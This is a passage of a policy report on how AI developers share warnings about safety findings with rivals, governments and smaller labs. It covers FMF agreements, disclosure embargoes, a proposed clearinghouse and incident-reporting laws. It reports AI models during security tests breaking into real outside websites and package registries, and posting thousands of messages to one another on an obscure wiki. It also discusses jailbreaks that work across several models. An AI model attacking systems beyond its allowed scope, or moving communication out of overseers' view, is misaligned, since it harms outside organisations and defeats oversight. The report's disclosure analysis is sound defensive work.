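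Anthropic had told Irregular three days before publishing its post. That private notice may have protected other labs more than the post did, because Irregular could close the connection for all its clients at once and check their old test records. Neither company has said exactly when Irregular told Meta, so Meta may have read Anthropic's post and begun asking questions before Irregular got in touch.

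How OpenAI found its second incident is less clear. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reported that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic had described the same mix-up in its post five days earlier. Both labs may have run the same exercise, and OpenAI may have recognised the description and checked. But Irregular could just as easily have told OpenAI, or OpenAI could have found the incident in the review it had been running since July.

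Google's confirmation came about four months after the test. It is not established that Irregular was involved, or that another lab's disclosure prompted Google to look. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also reported an incident months after it happened. A public post can reach a company like Moonshot even if no American lab would think to notify it directly, but there is no evidence that a post reached Moonshot in this case.

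The companies' public accounts mention several private warnings, none of them from one AI developer to another. OpenAI contacted JFrog, Hugging Face and the owners of other services that its models had used. Anthropic contacted Irregular, the three affected organisations and the team that runs PyPI, a public library of software packages. The labs may also have warned each other, since they can share information in confidence through the Frontier Model Forum. If they didn't, a few phone calls on 24 July could have warned other labs six days before Anthropic's post. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the Monday, a delay that could have left other labs' models in a test environment connected to the internet over the weekend.

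### What software vendors do once a flaw is public

A few weeks of news about a handful of labs can't show how large the effect of publication usually is. Researchers have better data on software companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to test whether vendors issue a repair, or patch, sooner once a flaw is public.

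In one model of how software vendors respond to flaws, disclosure multiplied the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so, by nearly two and a half. For example, a vendor with a constant 2% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 50 days on average. If publication raised that chance to 5%, the average would fall to 20 days. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

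This is good evidence that publicity makes companies act, but it doesn't settle how a lab should give its first warning. Many of the vendors knew about the flaw before it became public, so publication mainly put pressure on them by showing customers that the software was unsafe and letting attackers read about the flaw. The study therefore mainly supports publishing after a rival has ignored a private warning. For a first warning, a private message might tell the rival just as much.

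The flaws that became public early may also have differed from the others. Some may have been easier to repair, or criminals may already have been using them, and vendors might have fixed those quickly anyway. The researchers could allow only for differences they had measured, such as severity. They did get consistent results from a second public dataset.

*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined a situation closer to finding A, in which several vendors have the same flaw. Vendors patched faster when more of their direct competitors had the flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it. One likely reason is that releasing a patch usually reveals the flaw, so the other vendors can't count on keeping it quiet. A lab that strengthens its safeguards and explains why would put its rivals in a similar position.

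AI labs may respond less strongly than software vendors. A software company can usually write a patch, send it to its customers and announce that the problem is gone. Fixing a weakness in a model's safeguards may require retraining and may make the model refuse harmless requests. With finding C there may be nothing to patch, so we can infer little about what a warned lab would do from a figure for patching speed.

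### OpenAI's deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for publishing incidents in which its models misbehave. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

| Track | When OpenAI aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
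| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed deadline |

The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations. It has no timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it is investigating. It may also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or because it has agreed to let another company repair a flaw first. An employee who thinks the company should publish a case can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

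The six-day target is not especially demanding compared with July's disclosures. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, and Anthropic published four business days after identifying its incidents. But both companies were dealing with break-ins at other organisations. The deadlines could make a large difference for less dramatic cases, because OpenAI had often published nothing about them. The six reports it released with the new procedure included a case from October 2025, eleven months earlier.

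The procedure fits the test findings poorly. Finding B involves a contractor and the owners of the systems that the model entered, so it would probably go on the track with no deadline, even though it is the finding other labs need to hear about soonest. An initial notice would solve much of this problem, if OpenAI chose to issue one. Finding C may not qualify, because the procedure covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, and a dangerous capability need not involve any. Finding A is borderline, because a jailbroken model breaks its safety limits, but only because a person tricked it.

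How long other labs wait for a warning also depends on when OpenAI starts counting the six days. If it starts once reviewers have declared a case ready for disclosure, the case could wait for weeks before the deadline applies. For another lab, the delay begins when an OpenAI employee first has good evidence of the danger.

The deadlines are voluntary, and OpenAI can change them. OpenAI presented them as a first step towards shared standards and said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Shared standards would help most if they required labs to send a short notice early, since the July incidents suggest that a few facts can be enough to start a search.

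### What firms leave out

Lawyers have good reasons to slow a publication down, because a sentence that helps a rival's engineers could also help someone who wants to sue. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and OpenAI brought in outside lawyers to help it respond. It isn't known how much time legal review added to the full report, which also needed weeks of technical work. But OpenAI's notice of 21 July shows that a company can publish a basic warning in a day, even when the facts are embarrassing and legally risky.

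A firm may also decide not to publish at all. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's models took over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 of the models' posts on the wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

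Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relayed that report and a spokesperson's statement that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

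OpenAI had a point about the resemblance, since its full report on Hugging Face had already described models leaving messages for each other, but those messages were on an internal system. A lab that read the report and searched only its own servers would have missed models that were writing to an obscure website. The firm that makes a finding can't easily judge whether a detail is new enough to matter, because it doesn't know what its rivals have already checked.

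As with the wiki, OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including a break-in at RubyGems, another public library of software packages, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI also cautioned that its six reports of 16 September did not cover every case it knew about. Other labs therefore can't assume that OpenAI's models are free of a problem just because OpenAI hasn't published anything about it.

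## How do private briefings between labs work, and whom do they leave out?

A lab can tell its rivals in confidence what it isn't ready to publish. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement for doing so. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year deciding what it should cover and what legal protection they needed. Much of the agreement's value comes from settling those terms in advance. If two labs began negotiating only after one of them had found a dangerous flaw, they could spend weeks on the contract while the flaw stayed open.

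### What FMF members may share, and how they may use it

The agreement covers three categories of information, and only members may take part.

| Category | What it covers | Examples | Test finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; training data that someone has tampered with | A |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to frontier models, or manipulate them, without permission | Likely attackers and their methods | None |
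| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; model autonomy | C |

Finding B, the break-in caused by a contractor's faulty test environment, is harder to classify. The fault was in the environment rather than the model, and the "threats" category covers attacks on models, but here a model attacked someone else. A member could probably justify sharing the finding as a case of model autonomy. But a cautious lawyer might want a day or two before agreeing, and finding B allows the least time for that.

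According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026, members may use what they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, monitoring their systems, looking for weaknesses in them, preparing for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, closing known safety gaps in training, doing safety research and writing internal safety policies. So a member that received finding A could try the jailbreak on its own models, then use examples of it to train those models to refuse.

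The limits on use would be hard to enforce. If a lab shares finding C, its rivals learn that it has a new model with unusual skill in biology. They may add a biology test, as the agreement allows, but their managers may also bring forward a product launch, and nobody could easily prove that the finding was the reason. The sender can reduce this problem by describing what to test for and leaving out how well its model performs at anything else.

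Because the agreement is voluntary, a member that kept finding A to itself would break no promise. The FMF's public descriptions include no deadline for sharing and no penalty for silence. They mention legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but not who at each company may see a warning or how long the company may keep it.

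### The evidence that members warn each other

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", requests about biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful work. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

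All of this evidence comes from the FMF, which has an interest in showing that its scheme works. It hasn't said how many warnings members exchanged, how long the warnings took to arrive or which improvements followed. It could publish this information without revealing any jailbreaks.

The incidents of July 2026 provide a partial test of these briefings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all FMF members, but none has claimed that a warning through the FMF led it to an incident. Anthropic credited OpenAI's public notice, and Meta credited the contractor, Irregular.

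The FMF has also drafted a public scale for rating jailbreaks, which could make private warnings easier to act on. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it unlocks, how easy it is to discover, and how easy it is to deploy. A security team could see from the scores how seriously a rival took the problem. But the draft was open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the FMF advised against relying on it before then. Because the second score counts kinds of attack, a recipient also couldn't tell from a high score whether the jailbreak works on its own model.

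### The April 2026 sharing about copied models

More is known about an exchange on foreign companies copying American models. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which gives the new model many of the same abilities at a much lower cost. The companies call it adversarial when someone does it without permission.

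Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were using the FMF to recognise attempts at copying, identify who was responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models in this way.

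The benefit to the members' revenue is clearer than the benefit to the public. US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, though the press got this figure from an anonymous source. The public safety argument is that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and so may help someone make a deadly pathogen. That fear is reasonable, but the three labs hadn't shown how much distillation had contributed to Chinese models. A developer could also leave safeguards out of a model it trained without copying, so stopping distillation would protect the public only if it prevented or delayed dangerous abilities in models without safeguards.

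The FMF's limits on use can't establish whether this exchange was about safety, because blocking a suspicious account may protect both the public and the blocking company's sales. The exchange shows that rivals will cooperate when they have a commercial reason to, though uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared. A lab has less incentive to warn its rivals about finding A, since it would be helping competitors and might get nothing back.

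The exchange also makes the FMF an unlikely channel for warning Chinese developers, because its members were using it to track companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as a threat. But most Chinese labs release open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. If one of those models has a dangerous flaw, people outside China are exposed to it too.

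### Telling one rival before publication

A lab can also bypass the group and write to a single competitor before it publishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, told OpenAI about a weakness in ChatGPT on 30 August 2023. They published their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 90 days later, on 28 November.

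A one-to-one notice needs no committee or membership, and very few people learn the secret. But the finder has to know which company to write to. That is simple when the finder has tested the company's own product, as in this case, but much harder with finding B, where only the contractor may have the full list of clients. A company whose product nobody has tested may never be warned.

The FMF has helped make these contacts less haphazard. It shared lessons from Anthropic's publications on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models with researchers at other companies. The announcement of the agreement doesn't give the dates or name the companies, so it isn't clear how much of this they received before publication.

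### Who heard early about Heartbleed

A private warning leaves everyone who doesn't receive it exposed while it stays secret. This happened in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Ben Grubb pieced together a timeline for *The Sydney Morning Herald* of who had known about it and when.

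| Date in 2014 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| By 21 March | Google, whose engineers found the flaw and wrote a repair |
| By 31 March | Cloudflare |
| 1 April | OpenSSL's developers |
| By 3 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security company that found the flaw independently |
| By 4 April | Akamai |
| Before 7 April, exact date unknown | Facebook |
| 7 April | The public, including Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter and Cisco |

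Cloudflare and Akamai deliver web pages on behalf of other companies, so telling them protected many sites at once. Facebook's early notice is harder to explain, because Amazon Web Services, which rented servers to much of the web, had none. Akamai said it had heard from someone in the OpenSSL community. Personal contacts seem to have mattered more than how many people a company could protect.

Someone used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency before it closed its online tax services on 8 April. Earlier notice might have prevented the theft, but nobody could have told every organisation that used OpenSSL without telling attackers too. The makers of operating systems had a stronger case for early notice because they distribute fixes to everyone else. Several of them got only a few hours' notice, and the makers of Ubuntu, one of the most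 widely used systems, got none.

Codenomicon found the flaw about two weeks after Google did. The companies that knew early couldn't safely assume that nobody else would find it while they repaired their own systems. A lab that finds a jailbreak is in a similar position, since thousands of people try to break its rivals' models every day.

### Seven months of secrecy over Meltdown and Spectre

Heartbleed stayed secret for less than three weeks after Google wrote a fix, while the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted more than seven months. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processor design that could let one program read another's data. They were especially serious for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same machines.

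Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre on 1 June 2017, and soon afterwards about Meltdown. Project Zero normally published after 90 days, which would have meant 30 August. It extended the deadline because the repair required changes to processors, operating systems and browsers. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so on 3 January, after journalists and outside programmers began to work out the problem from changes to the Linux operating system.

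By then Google, Microsoft and Amazon had been preparing their cloud services for months. Smaller providers such as Scaleway and Packet learned of the flaws when the public did. DigitalOcean complained that Intel's embargo had kept it from fully understanding how the flaws might affect its customers. In the following days, several of these smaller rivals set up a chat channel to exchange information about repairs.

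Intel had not told the US government either. It explained to Congress in February 2018 that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the month before that Intel had warned some large customers early, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. CERT/CC, the coordination centre, also learned of the flaws from the public announcement. It first advised replacing the affected processors, which was impractical for almost everyone, but soon recommended installing software updates instead.

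No attacks using either flaw were known when the embargo ended, so the companies left out mainly suffered a frantic few weeks of repairs. The companies told in advance didn't have reliable repairs either, despite their long preparation. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing some of its updates because they were making computers restart unexpectedly. More testers might have caught this earlier, but a larger group would also have been more likely to leak the secret.

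AI labs have less excuse than Intel for such a long embargo. Intel's customers couldn't fully protect themselves until chip designers and software makers had coordinated their repairs. With finding A, each developer can usually strengthen its own model without waiting for the others, so the embargo mainly needs to last until they have done so. With finding C, the danger of spreading the information may justify a delay in telling the public the details, but it doesn't explain why a small developer should hear later than a large one.

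### Cohere's complaint

Some smaller developers already object to the largest labs working together on safety. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that a few dominant companies were using fear to gain control of the rules, and he compared them to a cartel. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would serve.

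Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, drew a comparison with credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three agencies to rate bonds for its rules on capital and, according to Cohere, never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez also told a summit in Toronto that a call by Anthropic's chief executive to loosen antitrust rules for safety work should raise concerns. He wanted the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry.

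Cohere sells models that compete with these companies' models, so it has commercial reasons to resist rules they write. Gomez was also complaining about standards and the pace of development, not about missing a warning. Still, the same few companies would learn of a danger first. A competitor outside the group can read and dispute a tough standard, but it would have little way of knowing about a warning it never received, so it couldn't object to being left out.

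The founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said in 2023 that membership was open to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. This published rule could exclude a developer whose models share a flaw with frontier models but are not frontier models themselves. In February 2026 the FMF planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but in May it still described this as future work.

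A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 showed how much two labs can know that others don't. The labs said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but were urging the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to newer encryption faster.

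The secrecy needn't stop smaller developers from protecting their own systems, since they can make the same move, but it makes it harder for them to check whether their models could find the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on cryptography, but their statement doesn't mention a private briefing to help other developers do the same. A short warning about what to test for could be useful even if it left out how the models found the weaknesses.

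Cohere does belong to a wider group that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and six other AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Their commitments included providing early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, though other companies could still join, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A promise of early warning is of limited use to a small developer unless it specifies who will receive the warning and how soon.

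### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Gomez's article appeared two days before OpenAI confirmed that the largest labs were planning a more formal arrangement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Infocom, a Greek news site.

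The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were undecided.

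The authority is modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA is more open than Gomez's rating agencies, since almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join it, whatever its size. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the AI companies' plan has no equivalent overseer.

The authority's founders hadn't decided who could join, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese financial news report by 李. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers who had no say in its standards.

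Leaving small companies out of the assessments may help them, because testing is expensive, but not warning them of dangers would harm them and their users. The authority could easily keep separate lists for the two purposes, so that a company too small to assess still heard about a jailbreak that worked on its models. However, the reported plans don't commit the authority to passing on warnings at all.

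By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the authority had opened or had settled its membership rules. A separate White House accord was further along. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting with officials. None of the milestones the White House announced involved warning other developers.

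### Are smaller developers too far behind to need a warning?

Smaller companies need prompt warning of findings A and B, even if their models are less capable than a large lab's. A flaw in safeguards can affect models they already sell, and a faulty test environment endangers every client that uses it. A large lab could most plausibly argue that smaller companies can wait to hear about finding C, because a less advanced developer may not yet have a model with the dangerous capability.

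An open-model developer left out of a private briefing may soon build a model with the same dangerous capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best models by about four months. Suppose a lab discovers a dangerous capability and tells a few large rivals about it under a 90-day embargo. If an open-model developer is four months, or roughly 120 days, behind, it would have about 30 days to prepare after the embargo ends. DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag, three to six months, would leave it between zero and about 90 days.

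Thirty days might be enough to add a test or a filter, but it would not be enough to remove dangerous biology texts from a model's training data, because the developer would have to do that before training began. Timing is especially important for open models, because once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or make anyone install a safer version.

The calculation is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's figure describes general capability, and a particular skill in biology might spread faster or more slowly. The figure also compares publicly available models, whereas the lab in finding C discovers the capability months before release. The calculation still holds if both developers take equally long to go from training to release, because the smaller developer's model will then show the capability in training about four months after the larger lab's did. If the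 larger lab delays its release for safety testing and the smaller one doesn't, the gap between public releases will understate how long the smaller developer has before its own model shows the capability in training.

Small developers also differ in how close they are. Many only adapt models that others have built, and a company that makes a translation tool may not need to hear about a biological capability. But the large lab can't reliably tell which small developers do need to hear about it. It may know roughly how capable their public models are, but it doesn't know what they have in training, which it would need to know before deciding that they could wait.

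### Open membership, tiers and automatic release

One remedy is to publish clear membership criteria that admit any developer that could face the same danger, has someone qualified to receive a warning, and can keep a secret. Requiring a good safety record, as the Frontier Model Forum's founding criteria may do, would exclude the careless developers whose models are most likely to cause harm.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced days after the attack on Hugging Face, shows that a much larger group is possible. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft, which also belongs to the FMF. Hundreds more were waiting for the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that runs the alliance, to vet them. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not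 members. A small developer could join the alliance and still miss the most important warnings if the labs most likely to discover a new danger share their findings elsewhere.

A large group is also less able to keep a secret. Tiered disclosure can reduce this risk by giving everyone the warning but only some people the dangerous details. The OpenSSL project adopted such a policy in September 2014, after Heartbleed. It tells the public that an important update is coming, without describing the flaw, and gives the makers of operating systems the details and fixes a few days early. The policy lists in advance who qualifies for early notice, which would have prevented some of the confusion over Heartbleed that April.

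For a jailbreak, the first tier of developers might receive the complete method and the second a description of the weakness and a way to strengthen safeguards against it. The second tier has to be able to act on what it gets. DigitalOcean's complaint about Intel shows that a warning helps little when the recipient can't judge how it is affected. A lab could also misuse the tiers to keep its fastest-growing competitor in the second, so it should sort developers by exposure rather than market share.

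The third remedy is automatic release. When the first developers receive a warning, they agree on a date to send it to all the others that might need it, unless someone can give a specific reason for delay. This would most help a company that the finder forgot or had never heard of. It would also require those who want to keep the warning secret to justify doing so, instead of requiring an outsider to ask for information that it doesn't know exists.

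If the wider release came after 30 days instead of 90, an open-model developer four months behind would have about three months to prepare instead of one. The large labs would still have a month's head start, which should be enough for many changes to safeguards. For the most dangerous findings, the wider release could go only to developers and leave out anything that would help someone reproduce the danger.

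Automatic release would probably help excluded developers more than open membership would, because they wouldn't have to apply and pass vetting before a danger appears. But it works only if the insiders can't keep moving the date. Project Zero had a 90-day rule in 2017, but the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted 216 days from its first warning. A lab could make delay harder by giving the warning at the start to someone outside the group, with instructions to send it to the remaining developers on the agreed date.

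## Can a safety institute or government clearinghouse pass the warning on?

A government body could hold a warning and send it on the agreed date to the developers that the largest labs leave out. California, New York and the EU have all written rules on what a lab must report to the government, but none of these rules requires the government to tell the lab's rivals.

### A coordinator between finders and defenders

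*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal for a US clearinghouse, is the most detailed design for a body that would pass warnings on. Its researchers interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities, and kept revising the plan in response to their criticism.

Under the plan, anyone who finds a dangerous capability could report it to the coordinator, whether they work for the developer, a testing contractor, a government or no organization. The coordinator would identify the kind of danger, judge how serious it is, and send the report to the defenders who can act on it. Each kind of danger would have a standing group of defenders led by one agency, so the coordinator could alert the whole group with a single message. If no agency was clearly responsible for a danger, such as a model's ability to copy itself and operate without human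 help, the coordinator would handle it until someone better placed took over.

The plan includes AI companies among the defenders because they can restrict a model, pause its training or help to develop countermeasures. It is meant to give defenders time to check that other companies' models don't pose the same danger. A government could also order tests of models trained on a similar scale. In the case of finding C, the unexpected biological capability, these tests would help greatly because the lab that discovered it can't test models its rivals are still training.

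The researchers proposed the coordinator as "a floor (rather than a ceiling)" for sharing information. A lab could still phone a rival directly, or an official it knew at the health department, so the design doesn't limit it to one report to the government.

The proposal considered four government bodies that could house the coordinator. The US safety institute, now CAISI, is not a regulator, so companies may be less afraid to talk to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had already received reports on AI capabilities. The Department of Energy's laboratories can test models on classified problems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the experience most relevant to warning rivals, because it already passes information about cyber threats to private companies.

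### How the coordinator would sort reports

If a coordinator forwarded everything, recipients would soon start to ignore it. The proposal therefore called for a common form and agreed thresholds for action, based on a system that CISA uses for software flaws. That system sorts flaws into categories such as "track", "attend" and "act", according to their likely effects and how easily someone could exploit them. The researchers preferred this to a numerical score because recipients can see from the category what to do. But people would still have to agree on what the words mean, because one official might use "high" for a capability that could kill ten people while another might reserve it for one that could kill a thousand.

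The researchers estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Each employee would handle roughly seven to 67 reports a year, which seems manageable. But the researchers assumed that most early reports would come from five to ten companies and would concern dangerous capabilities. Flaws such as finding A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, could be far more numerous. If companies also reported doubtful cases to avoid being punished for silence, urgent warnings could wait behind trivial ones. Known reporters, such as AI companies and established testers, could have an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

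### A new cyber capability, step by step

The proposal describes a hypothetical lab whose new model becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

1. Partway through training, the lab finds that the model can detect and exploit security flaws on its own.
2. The lab reports this to the government coordinator.
3. The coordinator sends the report to CISA, which leads the group for cyber threats.
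4. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the lab improves the security around its model and restricts how people can use it.
5. Over the following months, government agencies and the lab use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can repair them. Policymakers also require American AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
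6. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar skills and attacks, but the attack does little damage because the worst flaws have gone.

This is a good argument for telling the government early. Only the government could organise repairs across so many industries, and a public announcement in the first week would have shown the hostile country what to aim for.

The scenario is a weaker argument for relying on the government to warn other labs, because nobody in it warns them. Other developers hear only about new security requirements, which concern theft. A rival a few months behind could train a model with the same skills and release it without knowing what to test for.

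The proposal's second scenario, about an AI tool for designing viruses, has the same gap. The lead agency confirms the danger in a military laboratory and works with companies that make DNA to order. Nobody warns other developers, although some might be able to build a similar tool within six to 12 months. The proposal allows the coordinator to tell rivals, but it would need an explicit step to ensure that this happens.

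### What California, New York and the EU require

No US federal law in force sets up this system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create part of it. The table compares the bill's original text with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, and the EU's AI Act. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

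| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Not law |
| What developers report | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; dangerous deception by a model | Safety incidents, broadly as in California | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cyber breaches | Catastrophic harm; any theft of weights or loss of control; dangerous deception by a model |
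| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, two to 15 days depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if lives are at imminent risk |
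| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Developers may remove sensitive details from what they publish | Officials must keep the information confidential | Only staff who need to know may see reports |
| Must the recipient tell other developers? | No | No | No | No |

Whether a recipient *may* tell other developers is less clear. California's office can forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include private companies. It will also publish a yearly summary with the names removed. An official might be able to write a general alert that revealed nothing confidential about the company that reported. But a cautious official would probably want explicit legal permission first, so a lab can't count on an alert being sent.

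These rules apply differently to the three test findings. None of the incident-reporting duties clearly covers finding A, because a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm isn't an incident.

Finding B, in which a faulty test environment lets a model break into real systems, need not be reported to California's office unless someone dies or is injured, or the model deceives its developer in a dangerous way. Under the EU's Code, it could count as a serious cyber breach, which a company should report within five days. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers any "loss of control" but doesn't define the phrase. A prosecutor could say that the lab had lost control of a model that was attacking strangers' systems. The lab's lawyers could spend the whole 72 hours arguing that the model was doing the exercise it had been set and that the contractor was at fault.

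Finding C isn't an incident either, but California requires the largest developers to send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. A lab that discovered a capability the day after sending one summary might therefore not tell the government until the next. The Act would also create a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risk, which a lab could use to warn officials sooner.

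### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The bill's 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This starting point is sensible because it prevents a company from postponing its report until it has finished investigating. A developer that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The warning would then go no further than the Under Secretary, unless that official chose to do more. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer and to send Congress and the president a yearly summary without names, trade secrets or sensitive security details. The first summary would be due by 1 January 2028. Another client of the contractor in finding B would get no warning through this process in time to protect anyone.

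The need-to-know rule doesn't help either, because it limits access to "personnel", a term that doesn't clearly cover a rival's engineers. The simplest amendment would require the Under Secretary to decide, within a few days of each report, whether other developers are likely to face the same danger, and to warn them if so. The warning could leave out the reporting company's name and anything the recipients didn't need.

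According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final, renewable one. This power could protect the public even if the government never warned a rival, so a warning would be less necessary. But the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and most break-ins like finding B would fall far below that threshold. The Secretary would also have to justify an order against each developer separately, and would first need some reason to suspect that developer's model.

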